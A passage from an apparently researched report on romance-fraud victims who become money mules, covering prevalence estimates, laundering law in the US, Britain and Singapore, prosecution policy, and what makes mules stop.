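Official statements are usually about the second share. During the pandemic, IC3 told the public that criminals typically recruit unwitting mules through romance scams and, more recently, fake jobs. The statement gives no number and leaves out witting and complicit mules. It could be true even if only one in a hundred romance victims ever handled stolen money, as long as there were enough victims.

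### The Better Business Bureau's 30%

The BBB published *Fall in Love – Go to Jail* in February 2019. According to Public News Service (2019), the report said that there might be a million romance-fraud victims in the United States and that fraudsters had used 20 to 30% of them as mules in 2018. "Up to 30%" is therefore the top of a range, and the story mentions no survey, sample or case files behind that range.

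The two numbers are also hard to reconcile with other coverage. Between 20% and 30% of a million is 200,000 to 300,000 people, but Driggs, in *How online romance scams often turn victims into money mules*, put the number of victims used as mules in the thousands. Applying the percentage to official complaints instead gives roughly that number.

IC3 received more than 18,000 complaints of romance and confidence fraud in 2018, with losses of more than $362 million, up from about 15,000 complaints and $211 million in 2017. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which takes complaints separately, received 21,000 reports in 2018, with losses of $143 million, according to Leader Publications' *BBB* (2019).

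| Group of victims | Size | Mules, if 20% to 30% is right |
|---|---|---|
| FBI complaints, 2018 | 18,000 | 3,600 to 5,400 |
| FTC complaints, 2018 | 21,000 | 4,200 to 6,300 |
| BBB's possible total | 1,000,000 | 200,000 to 300,000 |

The percentage may have been meant to describe victims who come to official attention. If it is based on investigators' impressions, it describes the cases they see, which probably involve more mules than usual because investigators are looking for stolen money. It would then be wrong to apply it to a million people, most of whom never reported anything.

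The BBB's figure is best treated as an informed guess. It is some evidence that specialists thought the problem was common, but it can't be used to calculate how many mules there are. The complaint-based rows in the table are only an illustration.

### Huhn's 3 out of 22

Huhn's thesis, *Laundering Love*, at least allows a count. Three of the 22 victims knowingly laundered money, or about 14%.

Huhn's sample of 22 is too small to give a precise rate. Even if Huhn had picked the 22 people at random from all romance-fraud victims, the 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 5% to 33%. The BBB's 20% and 30% both fall within that interval, so Huhn's figure can't confirm or rule out either.

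The sample wasn't random, which adds errors that the range doesn't include. Only three offenders defrauded the 22 victims. One offender may launder money through every willing victim while another only wants gift cards, so we learn less from these victims than we would if each had a different offender. Researchers are also more likely to obtain an offender's messages if someone has investigated him, and moving large sums through mules can attract an investigation, which would push the share up. However, including unwitting mules in the count might make it higher.

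### What the FBI counted in 2025

According to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), IC3 received 23,159 complaints of romance and confidence fraud in 2025, with losses of $929 million, or about $40,000 per complaint. People aged 60 or over filed 44% of the complaints and reported 63% of the losses.

The FBI's figures don't show how many of the 23,159 were mules. The category includes both people tricked into laundering money or goods and people who lost their own, and the FBI doesn't count the two separately. The category also includes grandparent scams, in which a caller pretends to be a relative in trouble. Employment fraud, a separate category with 24,688 complaints, also mixes people who lost money with people who laundered it.

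Each complaint is assigned only one crime type, so many romance victims are probably counted under other types. IC3 received 61,559 complaints of cryptocurrency investment fraud in 2025, with losses of $7.2 billion, and the FBI lists dating apps among the places where these frauds begin. If a tenth of those complaints involved romance-baiting, adding them would raise the number of romance complaints by more than a quarter.

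For the first time in IC3's 25 years, the annual report also had a section on complaints involving artificial intelligence, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI*. There were 22,364 such complaints, with losses of $893 million. Romance or confidence fraud accounted for only 626 of these complaints (less than 3%) and $19 million of the losses (about 2%).

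The real share involving AI is probably higher. The FBI applies the AI label when a complaint refers to AI, and someone who has spent months chatting with a program may think a person wrote the messages. Similarly, the FBI says many victims of investment fraud don't realise how far AI may be involved.

### Counts of mule accounts

British figures on mules are more recent than most. Cifas runs the National Fraud Database, to which banks and other companies report suspected fraud. Cifas' *Fraudscape 2026* (2026) reports more than 22,000 cases in 2025 in a new money-muling category. Cifas' *Nearly three in five (59%) fraud-risk cases linked to identity fraud* (2026) reports more than 13,000 cases in the first half of 2026, 69% more than in the first half of 2025.

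Part of that increase came from better detection and from the new category itself, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Fraud Cases Hit Record High in 2026*, so the number of mules didn't necessarily rise by 69%. Cifas' numbers support this. An increase of 69% to 13,000 implies about 7,700 cases in the first half of 2025, which leaves about 14,300 for the second half if the yearly total uses the same definition. The count would then have jumped during 2025, when the category was new, and fallen slightly afterwards.

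Banks find far more mule accounts than Cifas records. *Money Mule Accounts*, a blog post by the fraud-prevention software vendor Outseer, quotes Britain's financial regulator as saying that the largest banks closed 226,957 mule accounts in a year, up from 184,935 the year before. The newer figure is about ten times Cifas' total for 2025. One mule can have several accounts, and a bank presumably needs less evidence to close an account than to report its holder to a shared database.

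The two counts can move in opposite directions. Payments Industry Intelligence's *UK money mule surge highlights fraud as national security threat* reports that Cifas filings fell by 17% in the first half of 2025, mostly because companies filed fewer cases about people under 30, even though mule accounts surged.

Police from 26 countries, some outside Europe, identified 10,759 mules and 474 recruiters in a 2023 operation with Europol, the EU's police agency. They arrested 1,013 people, according to the European Banking Federation's *Paper trail ends in jail time for 1013 money mules*. Such totals depend heavily on how many officers were looking and for how long.

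### Whether anyone records how mules were recruited

None of these totals separates romance victims from other mules. Cifas names job scams, "business opportunities" and overpayment for goods sold online as common lures. It doesn't mention romance, but it also doesn't say how many mules each lure brought in.

A bank can see when money arrived and where it went, but not why the customer agreed to move it. *Following the Fraud*, a report by the British defence and security think tank RUSI, used Lloyds Bank's data on mule accounts to trace the money. Over half of it left within an hour, according to Payments Industry Intelligence, but that speed doesn't show whether the account holder was deceived by a supposed partner, looking for work or taking a cut.

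Industry surveys come a little closer. The Paypers' *Mule account handovers in 2026* reports a 2026 survey in which 72% of respondents said that the account holder had not volunteered in at least half of their cases. But this is a share of respondents rather than of mules, and it combines romance scams, fake jobs and false investments. The Home Office survey did ask who had made the request, and Jeffreson and colleagues attribute 14% of mule activities to a romantic partner. That figure includes partners met in person, and the sample can't be used to estimate prevalence.

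Known British mules tend to be young, while American romance-fraud complainants are much older, which gives a rough clue to how much the two groups overlap. Cifas found that 57% of its mule cases in early 2026 involved people under 30. Cardiff University's *Nearly half of money laundering offences in England and Wales* reports that 8,956 of the 14,493 money-laundering arrests there between January 2020 and January 2025 were of adults under 30. In data from the credit-reference company Experian, cited by Kingston, Cooper and colleagues, 69.6% of known British mules were under 40.

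If few of the mules under 30 began as romance-fraud victims, then such victims could make up at most about 43% of Cifas' cases, and only if every older mule had been one. The true share is probably well below that, because fake jobs and paid recruitment catch older people too. The assumption about mules under 30 is uncertain, though, because young people also fall for romance fraud, and the ages of complainants in one country are a poor guide to the ages of victims in another. This is a reason to doubt that most British mules come from romance fraud, but the share of romance-fraud victims who become mules could still be high.

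### How reporting distorts the figures

Shame keeps many romance victims from reporting, and those who have moved stolen money may also fear prosecution. Suppose 200 out of 1,000 victims become mules, which is 20%. If 10% of the other victims complain but only 5% of the mules do, mules will make 10 of the 90 complaints, or 11%.

The complaint figures could also overstate the share of victims who become mules. The woman near Atlanta who moved money for Yusuf went to the police after her bank closed her accounts. A victim who only buys gift cards gets no such warning and may never find out that she was deceived. So we can't simply adjust the figures upwards.

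Police arrest figures may overrepresent deceived people, including romance victims, because unwitting mules are the easiest to trace. Court records probably underrepresent them, since prosecutors tend to charge people who ignored warnings.

The same person can also appear under several headings. In the invented example, IC3 will probably record the building firm's report of its stolen $40,000 as business email compromise. If Ruth, who received the money, complains about her fiancé, IC3 will record romance fraud. Her bank may report her as a mule, and the police may list her as a suspect. If she never complains, the records may list her only as the holder of the account that received the money. Real cases are just as hard to classify, and CBS News found that prosecutors often have to decide how to charge people who went from target to accomplice.

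### What data would settle it

To find the share of victims who become mules, researchers would need a random sample of victims that included people who never reported the fraud. If the true share is around 25%, about 300 victims would be enough to measure it to within five percentage points. If one adult in a hundred had been a romance-fraud victim in the past year, researchers would have to interview about 30,000 people to find those 300. That would be expensive, so it would make sense to add questions about romance fraud and mule activity to a large national crime survey.

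Anonymity would make people who fear prosecution more willing to admit moving money. In an anonymous online survey of 1,000 British adults, described in *Millions of people in the UK are being drawn into bribery* (Gould, 2025), 11% said someone had asked them to help move money in the past year, and 7% said they had done it. Police record only about 3,000 money-laundering offences a year.

But that survey's results depend heavily on its wording. The 11% corresponds to 5.8 million adults, so 7% would be about 3.7 million, or 16 times the number of mule accounts the largest banks closed. The researchers asked about invitations to receive and transfer funds for others, and some people who said yes may have just been splitting a restaurant bill. A better questionnaire would ask where the money came from, where it went, and whether the respondent had ever met the person who made the request.

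To estimate the share of mules who began as romance victims, researchers would have to take a random sample of confirmed mule accounts and find out how each holder was recruited. Cifas could add the recruitment route to its new category. Investigators would need to check holders' answers against their messages where possible, because a paid mule has an obvious reason to claim falsely to be a romance victim. The UK government's planned pilot, in which Cifas and the City of London Police share data on how common mules are, would be a natural place to start.

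Researchers should also ask victims who never moved money whether the fraudster asked them to. If fraudsters asked 40 out of 200 victims to move money and 30 agreed, only 15% of all the victims would have become mules, but 75% of those asked would have. Neither the BBB's estimate nor Huhn's 3 out of 22 separates victims who refused from victims who were never asked.

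## When the law treats a victim as an offender

In the United States, Britain and Singapore, whether moving stolen money counts as laundering depends on what the person knew, suspected or should have noticed. The threshold differs between the three countries, so a romance-fraud victim could be innocent in one and face prison in another for the same transfer.

Under laundering laws, a victim's liability depends mainly on whether she knew the money was stolen, not on whether she knew the romance was fake. If she believes the money belongs to her fiancé, she has made a mistake of fact, which can be a defence. Knowing it is stolen but thinking she may legally pass it on is a mistake of law, which usually isn't a defence. Official warnings that even unwitting mules can go to prison tend to obscure this distinction.

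### Knowledge and wilful blindness in the United States

Under section 1956 of the criminal code, the main federal laundering statute, a prosecutor must prove that the money came from one of a long list of crimes, including wire fraud. The defendant must have known that it came from some kind of felony, though not which one. She must also have had a further purpose or piece of knowledge, such as knowing that the transfer was designed to hide the money's source. The maximum sentence is 20 years. Section 1957, which covers transactions above $10,000, does not require that further purpose or knowledge and carries up to 10 years.

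Wilful blindness can take the place of knowledge. The leading definition comes from a dispute over deep fryers, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S. A* (2011). A Hong Kong company had copied a French firm's fryer and then hired a lawyer to search for patents without telling him what it had copied. The Court set two requirements:

1. The defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists.
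2. The defendant must take deliberate actions to avoid learning of it.

The Court contrasted this with recklessness (knowing of a substantial and unjustified risk) and negligence (failing to notice a risk one should have known about), neither of which is enough. Although this was a civil case, the justices took the test from criminal law. The Congressional Research Service's *Intent Standard for Induced Patent Infringement* (2011) noted that the ruling could apply to every federal crime that requires knowledge.

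Justice Anthony Kennedy dissented, and two of his objections matter for romance victims. He pointed out that a person can think a fact is highly probable and still conclude that it isn't true. A victim might admit that her story sounds like a fraud and believe her lover anyway. The Model Penal Code, an influential model for American criminal laws, makes an exception for people who actually believe the fact does not exist, but the majority's two requirements don't state one. Kennedy also suggested that blame may depend on why someone avoids the truth. The majority's test does not distinguish between a woman who avoids it because she can't bear to lose her fiancé and one who does so to protect a commission.

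The second requirement gives more protection, because failing to check a story is not enough to meet it. In the fryer case, the Court was persuaded by the fact that the company had withheld key information from its own lawyer. A mule might do something similar by giving her bank a false story so that its staff can't tell her what they think of the true one. Lori Kimball's lies to crypto.com and Thread Bank could be an example, although she may have lied to keep her accounts open rather than to avoid learning the truth.

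Investigators sometimes describe a lower standard. In KSL's *Jailed for love*, FBI agent Drew Scown said a person could be "on the hook" if there were enough warning signs that a reasonable person should have worked it out. That is close to negligence, which the Supreme Court has ruled out as a substitute for knowledge. Obvious signs still help the prosecution, because a jury may decide the defendant must have noticed them. State laws vary. In Utah, according to KSL, prosecutors generally have to show that the person knew or believed the property was probably stolen.

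### Suspicion in Britain

Under Britain's Proceeds of Crime Act 2002, money counts as "criminal property" if it comes from a crime and the accused knows or suspects that it does. In *R v Da Silva* (2006), a case under an earlier law, the English Court of Appeal said that suspicion means thinking there is a more than fanciful possibility that the relevant facts exist, and that a vague feeling of unease is not enough. The prosecutor doesn't have to show that the accused thought the crime was likely or took steps to avoid finding out. The maximum sentence is 14 years.

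A person who becomes suspicious can protect herself by reporting her suspicion to the authorities and getting their consent before she moves the money. Her liability therefore depends largely on when she first became suspicious. If she became suspicious a week after a transfer, she did not commit an offence by making it, but she may commit one by spending what is left of the money.

### Rashness and negligence in Singapore

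Singapore changed its law because it was prosecuting so few money mules. In *Second Reading of the CDSA and CMA Bills*, government minister Josephine Teo (2023) told parliament that police had investigated more than 19,000 mules from 2020 to 2022, but prosecutors had charged fewer than 250, or about 1.3%. Most mules said they hadn't known the money was linked to crime, and Teo blamed the low number of charges on the need to prove that they knew or had reasonable grounds to believe it was.

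The Parliament of Singapore's *Corruption, Drug Trafficking and Other Serious Crimes (Confiscation of Benefits) (Amendment) Act* (2023) added lesser money laundering offences, which came into force in February 2024. According to the Singapore Police Force's *CDSA and CMA Bill Amendments*, someone who has some suspicions but carries on without making further enquiries commits rash money laundering, which carries up to five years in prison. Someone who carries on despite red flags that an ordinary, reasonable person would notice, even if she missed them herself, commits negligent money laundering, which carries up to three years. The older offence, which carries up to ten years, remains.

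Section 55A creates a further offence aimed at common mule behaviour. It applies, for example, to a person who helps someone keep criminal money and fails to take reasonable steps to find out where the money came from, or who and where the other person is. It can also apply because the sum is out of proportion to the accused's known income. She then has a defence if she can prove that she didn't know the money was criminal and had no reasonable ground to believe it was. She has to prove this herself, although Teo said the overall burden of proof stays with the prosecution. In her speech *On the Computer Misuse Act*, the opposition MP Sylvia Lim pointed out that the bill would criminalise laundering done unknowingly.

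In her closing speech, Teo said the government did not intend to punish people who had been genuinely tricked, or whose family or friends had betrayed their trust. But she also listed red flags, including a contact who never appears in person and has a well-rehearsed reason for needing someone else's account. A romance victim has been tricked, but she has also seen these red flags, so whether she is prosecuted depends largely on how officials use their discretion.

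In Singapore, an advisory panel recommended that prison sentences for some mules start at six months, according to Singapore Law Watch's *Money mules in scam cases should get jail time*. The panel's guidelines don't bind judges, but The Star's *More than 230 money mules charged under new Singapore sentencing guidelines* (2025) reports that all the adult offenders went to jail. The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Second Reading of the Criminal Law (Miscellaneous Amendments) Bill* describes a later proposal to introduce caning for mules as well as scammers. Singapore doesn't cane men over 50 or women of any age, so many romance victims would be exempt.

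### Ruth under the three laws

Suppose that Ruth, the invented mule, again receives $40,000 from the building firm and wires half of it abroad for her fiancé. Only her thoughts and her response to them change:

- **Ruth checks.** She asks for the contract behind the fee and rings the client named on it. An accomplice answers and confirms everything.
- **Ruth misses a sign.** The payment reference names an invoice from a supplier she has never heard of. She doesn't think about it.
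- **Ruth suspects.** She reads the reference, wonders whether the money is stolen, and sends the wire.
- **Ruth avoids the answer.** She thinks the money is probably stolen. A bank clerk offers to ring the building firm, and she refuses because she is afraid of what it will say.

| | US federal law | UK | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks | Not guilty | Not guilty | Probably not guilty, but may have to prove it |
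| Misses a sign | Not guilty | Not guilty | Negligent: up to 3 years |
| Suspects | Not guilty | Up to 14 years | Rash: up to 5 years |
| Avoids the answer | Up to 10 or 20 years, depending on the charge | Up to 14 years | Up to 10 years |

Of the three countries, only Singapore punishes Ruth for missing a warning sign. If she suspects the money is criminal and moves it anyway, she is guilty in Britain and Singapore but not in the United States. Her maximum sentence is much higher in Britain than in Singapore, because the British offence has no lower grade for people who only suspected.

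These differences may shrink in practice because nobody can observe what Ruth was thinking. If she suspected something and kept quiet, an American prosecutor could argue that she did so on purpose to avoid learning the answer.

### Innocent agency

If Ruth is innocent, the crime still has an offender. Under the doctrine of innocent agency, the law treats a person who gets an innocent person to commit a crime as if he had done it himself. The textbook example is an adult who sends a small child to steal. Under a similar rule in American federal law, anyone who wilfully causes another person to carry out a criminal act is punishable as though he had carried it out himself.

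In March 2023, Sabrina Eddy, a casino worker in Colorado, carried bricks of cash out of the Monarch Casino's vault, then returned for more, taking $500,000 in all. Evans reports in *Charges were dismissed against a woman accused of stealing* that prosecutors dropped the case after investigating, and that conspirators had probably tricked her. Cameras had recorded her taking the money, but theft also requires criminal intent.

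The doctrine doesn't help a mule who is partly to blame. If Ruth suspects the money is stolen, a British court can convict her of laundering and the fraudster of his own part in it. The doctrine also does little for the building firm when the fraudster is abroad and unidentified, because the police can find Ruth but not him, even though he may be fully responsible in law.

### Why duress seldom fits

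Some mules carry on because the fraudster threatens them. Duress can excuse a crime, but English and American courts generally require a threat of death or serious injury, and the defendant must have had no reasonable chance to escape or get help. In American federal cases, the defendant usually has to prove duress.

Most threats in romance fraud are not threats of serious injury, though they can be terrifying. A fraudster may threaten to publish intimate pictures, end the relationship or tell the police about earlier transfers. He is also usually far away, and a victim who moves money over several months has many opportunities to call the police between transfers.

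Laura Kowal, whose note suggested that she feared for her life, came closer to meeting the legal test for duress. If she had lived to face charges, her lawyer could have used the note as evidence. A prosecutor would probably have replied that she had a year to ask for help. A frightened person may doubt that the police can protect her or fear that they will arrest her, but courts have kept the defence narrow because it is easy to claim and hard to disprove.

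### Deception as a reason for a lighter sentence

A victim who has no defence can still ask the judge for a lighter sentence. By pleading guilty to laundering, she admits that she knew the money was criminal or avoided finding out, but not that she knew the relationship was fake. Because she was deceived about the relationship, she may be less blameworthy than someone who laundered money for profit.

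Glenda Seim, a widow from Kirkwood, Missouri, began an online relationship in 2014 with a man who said he was an American stuck in Nigeria. They communicated only by text. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Kirkwood resident pleads guilty for identity theft* (2021) describes how she first sent him money from her pension, then pawned electronics he sent her. The pawnshops paid less than he wanted, so she began depositing fraudulent cheques and collecting unemployment benefits for people she didn't know. One deposit was a $100,000 cheque drawn on another romance victim's retirement account. She kept part of the money.

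Wire-transfer companies, banks, local police and federal agents all warned her, but she continued until February 2021. By then she had attempted transactions worth between $550,000 and $1.5 million. That November, at age 81, she pleaded guilty to two counts of identity theft.

Sentencing guidelines called for Seim to serve four years in prison, according to St. Louis Public Radio's *How a Kirkwood octogenarian became an international money mule* (2022), but the prosecutor, Tracy Berry, asked for mercy. Seim had shown "extreme remorse" and made a public warning video for the FBI. Her lawyer had taken her through the lies one at a time and eventually saw her realise what had happened. The judge ordered her to repay her victims and put her on probation, for five years according to the Riverfront Times' *Elderly Fraud Victim Turned Money Mule Gets Probation* (2022).

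Jennifer Gosha, the Chicago-area postal worker, pleaded guilty before her trial. She had tried to do so in January 2024, CBS News reports, but backed out when the judge told her that a plea would make her a felon and put her post office pension at risk. Later that year she admitted wire fraud and lying to a federal agent, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Chicago-Area Residents Sentenced to Federal Prison* (2024).

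CBS News' *Romance scam "money mules" sentenced* reports that Gosha received three years' probation, the first six months under house arrest. Her former boyfriend, Anthony Ibekie, got 20 years and his partner in the fraud got 10. Gosha's lawyer said the judge had recognised a "great disparity" in how much she was to blame.

Wire fraud requires an intent to defraud, so Gosha's plea contradicts her earlier statement that she had not taken part knowingly. But she had been facing up to 30 years in prison, and a defendant in that position may plead guilty to limit the risk. Her plea is therefore weaker evidence of what she believed than a jury's verdict would have been. The second charge, lying to an agent, did not depend on what she knew about the money when she moved it, so prosecutors can use such a charge when knowledge is hard to prove.

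Some defendants go to prison instead of getting probation, as Kimball did for a year and a day. Probation can also come with a large debt. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Missouri Woman Sentenced to 3 Years of Probation* reports that a judge ordered a 79-year-old who had moved money for a lottery fraud to repay $1.97 million.

### Victims who went to the police

In July 2026, KSL reported on a Utah woman who had spent three nights in jail. Matching details suggest that she is Christina Ott, whose story the station first told about five years earlier.

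Ott thought she was helping to open a restaurant in Salt Lake City. When her suitor kept finding reasons not to visit, she refused to send any more money until he came. He stopped replying, and she reported him to the police in Layton. Five months later, at Christmas, she went to visit a nephew on a military base. A routine background check found a warrant from Powell County, Kentucky, and officers handcuffed her in front of her children and grandchild.

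Kentucky prosecutors accused her of taking $46,250 from a bank there, a crime that carried five to ten years in prison. They later offered to drop the felony charge and spare her jail if she paid $5,000. She was considering the offer when KSL last updated the story. Neither account says whether the warrant was related to her own report.

KSL's 2026 story mentioned no charge against the other Utah woman, who had relabelled parcels for a fake employer. Ashley Upkins, president of the National Bar Association, told the station that the authorities often charge people first and "figure it out later". Even someone who is eventually cleared may spend months going to court and paying a lawyer.

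The woman near Atlanta who moved money for "Yusuf" also went to the police herself, in 2026, and learned that she might have committed a crime. In the same WSB-TV report, an FBI agent urged victims to come forward within a couple of days, while they still have a chance of recovering the money. A victim who has moved money for someone else can't follow that advice without giving the police evidence against herself.

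### How often the United States prosecutes

American agencies deal with most suspected mules by sending letters to warn them that they are helping a fraud and could be prosecuted if they continue. Since 2018, the agencies have run a series of two- to three-month campaigns called the Money Mule Initiative.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Announces Landmark Money Mule Initiative* covers the first two rounds, and the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Eastern District of Texas and *ABA Banking Journal* cover the third. KSL quoted the fourth round's total in 2026 without saying that it dated from 2021. The later figures come from the department's *U.S. Law Enforcement Disrupts Networks Used to Transfer Fraud Proceeds* and *U.S. Law Enforcement Takes Action Against More Than 3,000 Money Mules*.

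| Year announced | Mules or actions | Warning letters | People charged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | About 400 | Not given | About 10, judging by the next year's increase |
| 2019 | Over 600 | Over 500 | More than 30 |
| 2020 | About 2,300 | About 2,000 | More than 35, including arrests |
| 2021 | 4,750 | About 4,670 | More than 30 |
| 2023 | Over 4,000 | Over 4,000 | More than 25 |
| 2024 | Over 3,000 | About 2,970 | More than 20 |

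The growth came almost entirely from letters. From 2019 to 2024, the campaigns produced roughly 140 charges, compared with some 14,650 mules or actions, a rate of about 1%. Singapore's government considered a similar rate too low.

A mule's chance of prosecution is higher than 1%, because prosecutors also bring cases between campaigns, and someone who gets a letter one year may face charges the next. But many of the people charged had not been deceived. One was an accountant accused of laundering about $35 million through some 80 bank accounts for fees. The announcements don't include the number of romance victims among those charged.

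### The dispute over prosecution

A mule's own suffering doesn't reduce the harm to the next victim. Law enforcement records show that one of Kowal's first payments to "Frank Borg", $75,000, went to Gosha, Ibekie and their co-defendant. Gosha said that she too was the victim of a romance scam. Kowal later moved money herself. Four people testified about their losses at Ibekie's trial, including a retired dentist in his seventies with early dementia who had lost his savings.

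The case for prosecution is strongest when the mule has ignored a warning. In the 2023 campaign, prosecutors in California charged a woman who they said kept helping a fraud after law enforcement warned her. She had opened 11 accounts at seven financial institutions. Berry, who prosecuted Seim, recalled a victim who told officers that she knew all about this kind of fraud, sent them links to television episodes about it, and then stole from her own relatives. Warning letters would be empty threats if such people faced no consequences.

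Teo argued more broadly that mules have no reason to stop if they can escape prosecution by claiming ignorance. She said fraudsters had coached people who sold their logins for Singapore's national digital identity service on how to lie to the police. Her argument is persuasive for people who rent out their accounts, and many of the mules Singapore investigated had done it for money, but it is much weaker for romance victims. The threat of prison can't deter someone from laundering if she thinks she is helping her fiancé with his business. A negligence law might encourage her to check his story, but only if she sees some reason to doubt it.

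Prosecutors also tend to charge the people who are easiest to find. In a speech published by NTUC, Singapore's trade union federation, an MP who had served in the police welcomed caning for scammers but said that the most vulnerable people often get caught as mules while syndicate bosses stay offshore.

In *Federal Agents Warn of an Alarming New Trend*, an American defence lawyer who publishes as cryptocriminaldefenselawyer called for a national diversion programme for romance victims who become mules. Prosecutors would put the mules under supervision similar to probation instead of taking them to trial. The mules might have to repay their victims, and those who completed the programme would avoid a criminal record. The lawyer represents people who would benefit, but the proposal has precedent because the Justice Department already uses diversion for other offenders.

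Diversion might have changed little in Gosha's daily life, since she got probation anyway, but it could have spared her the felony conviction and the risk to her pension that made her withdraw her first plea. Seim is a harder case because she ignored so many warnings and kept some of the money. If a programme accepted her, it would be difficult to refuse anyone else who claimed to have been in love.

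Diversion would also do little to encourage reporting, because it starts only once a prosecutor has a case. During the Singapore debate, an MP suggested a more direct remedy, exempting people from criminal liability for negligence if they reported the transactions quickly. Teo said the authorities would take prompt reporting into account but refused to guarantee immunity. Her caution is understandable, since a complicit mule could wait until the bank froze the account before reporting the transactions. But parliament could have limited the protection to people who come forward before the bank or police contact them and who hand over their messages. That would have excluded most of those mules, while giving someone like Ott a reason to call the police as soon as she became suspicious.

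## What makes people stop

In a study that the Home Office published in July 2026, Jeffreson and colleagues asked nine former money mules how they had stopped. They also interviewed eleven professionals (five from support organisations, four from law enforcement and two from banks) and surveyed 208 people online. Everyone in the survey had said they would consider moving money or lending out an account, and 99 had done so in the previous five years.

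Those 99 people described 251 activities. In 80% of them, the request came from a friend (51%), a relative (15%) or a romantic partner (14%), whom the mule might know only online. One-off transfers made up 36% of the activities.

Jeffreson and colleagues found three main ways out. Some mules recognised that something was wrong, often after talking to a friend or relative. Others lost trust in the recruiter. In the remaining cases somebody else ended it, either a bank, the police or a recruiter who stopped asking. The nine interviewees, whose names are invented, stopped as follows:

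| Mule | Recruited by | What ended it |
|---|---|---|
| Linda | A fake translation firm | The survey's questions described her job |
| Claire | A friend | The requests stopped |
| Andrea | A colleague | Her bank froze her account and the police contacted her |
| Suzanne | A friend | There was only one request |
| Rachel | A former colleague | Bank staff noticed that the sender's details didn't match his |
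| Kathryn | A fake marketing firm | She couldn't withdraw her own money |
| Leanne | Her abusive partner | She escaped to her mother's house |
| Josh | A fake distribution firm | No stock arrived, and his parents told him to stop |
| Harry | A rapper's contact on Snapchat | His bank closed the account |

The three ways out can overlap. Josh thought his job was to distribute products, but within a day he received money to send abroad and no products. He began to distrust the recruiters but was not yet sure anything was wrong, and he went to the post office anyway. While filling in the transfer form, he asked his parents for advice, and he stopped when they told him to abandon it.

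Police officers told the researchers that recruiters generally use a mule until the authorities notice, but this wasn't true of Claire's and Suzanne's recruiters. The officers may have this impression because they mostly meet mules the authorities have noticed. In the survey, only 13% of the mules said a bank had closed their account, and 30% said nothing had happened to them as a result of being a mule.

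The survey isn't representative of mules in general. Most respondents came from a research panel, and some may have been ordinary fraud victims who misunderstood the questions. For the interviews, the researchers excluded anyone still moving money or facing prosecution, so everyone they spoke to had stopped. Their accounts show how people get out, but not why others in the same position carry on. The study also provides little direct evidence about romance fraud, because none of the nine interviewees had a false online lover, and Leanne lived with the partner who used her account.

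### Why romance fraud can last longer

All nine episodes lasted less than a month. Lori Kimball moved stolen money for almost two years after a police officer warned her. Glenda Seim, who continued until 2021, said the warnings had started in 2015, according to Scambusters' *Money mule scam victims could face jail time*.

Long cases are more likely to reach the courts and the news because more money passes through the accounts, so the typical romance-fraud mule probably stops sooner than Kimball or Seim did. The New Jersey mail carrier moved money for about two months, and Denise's relationship lasted six months.

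Still, there is reason to expect romance fraud to last longer than a fake job, because an employer's promises soon fall due. Josh became suspicious when no stock arrived, and reshippers expect their first wages after a month. A lover who promises to visit or marry can always find a reason to delay. Christina Ott refused to send her suitor more money until he visited as promised, and he stopped replying.

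Isolation also makes it harder to stop. People with a vague doubt often mention it to someone, whose reaction helps them decide whether to take it seriously. Linda talked to her husband and Josh to his parents. A romance-fraud victim may have nobody to ask except the fraudster, who will have an explanation ready. Leanne's partner blocked her friends and relatives, and she thought they had blocked her. She said she believed what he told her because she "only had him".

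In the survey, 58% of the mules had experienced isolation or loneliness in the past five years, compared with 47% of people who were willing to move money but hadn't. Embarrassment can also isolate someone who has plenty of friends. A support worker told the researchers that fraud victims hesitate to tell their families because they expect to hear "how could you fall for that?" If a friend has already called the lover a fraud, the victim may not mention the lover's next request.

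### Warning letters

American agencies rely mainly on warning letters, which briefly explain how the fraud works. Officers often ask the recipient to sign. In 2021 the U.S. Department of Justice told local police that the "vast majority" of recipients stop moving money, but gave no figures.

But Natalie Reda, the retired postal inspector, told CBS News that mules would often "keep doing it" after a first warning. Both accounts may be right, because Reda was talking about romance schemes, while the letters also go to people with fake jobs. Giving up the person she expects to marry may be harder for a victim than leaving a fraudulent employer after a few weeks.

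It is also unclear how the department knows who has stopped. The department advised officers to arrange, "if possible", to be alerted if the person continues, which suggests that in some cases nobody is checking. A mule who moves to another bank could easily look like one who has stopped. Some recipients certainly carried on. The Administration for Community Living, a US government agency, said in its account of the 2021 campaign that the authorities filed civil suits against people they had previously warned.

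Even an accurate count of people who stopped would overstate the effect of the letters, because many mules stop anyway. Suppose 100 mules receive a letter and 90 never move stolen money again. If 60 had already stopped by the time it arrived, the letter stopped at most 30. The episodes in the Home Office study were short, so the number who have already stopped could be large.

The same problem affects Britain's "cease and desist" notices, in which police tell a suspected mule to stop and threaten further action. Compliance is voluntary, though a notice may show up on an enhanced criminal-record check. Officers told Jeffreson and colleagues that the notices work well for people who have made only one or a few transfers, but these are the people most likely to stop without one. Police forces use the notices inconsistently, and none of the nine interviewees had received one. The researchers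 called for an evaluation that includes reoffending rates.

As part of *Laundering Love*, Christopher Huhn wrote a different letter that explains romance fraud to victims as well as warning them about acting as a mule. His findings suggest this could help, because the three mules whose messages he studied knew they were committing a crime but denied that their relationships were false. A letter that only threatened prosecution would have told them something they already knew.

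Huhn's summary of the thesis mentions no trial of the letter. One letter may not outweigh months of daily messages from the fraudster, and the victim may show it to him and ask him to explain it. Police could test the letter by sending it to some romance-fraud victims and the ordinary one to others, chosen at random, then asking banks six months later how many in each group had moved more suspicious money. In 2024 Canadian police sent warning letters to ten mules in British Columbia, a new tactic there, according to the Quesnel Observer. Ten people would be easy to follow up, but a reliable comparison would need hundreds.

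### Questions from bank staff

DefenseStorm's *Romance Scam to Money Mule* (2024) describes a 65-year-old retired pastor who went to a National Australia Bank branch to send about $1 million to three accounts for his fiancée. A clerk, Rosa Sakr, asked what the transfers were for, and he couldn't explain clearly. After she and her manager learned that he had never met his fiancée and that the money had recently arrived in his account, they refused to send it.

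Barry insisted that the engagement was real and pleaded with the staff to make the transfers. The money turned out to belong to a customer of another bank who had fallen for a false invoice, and it went back to that customer. The staff identified the fraud by asking questions, but the questions didn't persuade Barry, and he stopped because the staff refused to make the transfers. DefenseStorm, which sells fraud-detection software, was retelling a success that the bank had publicised, so the case doesn't show how often such questions work.

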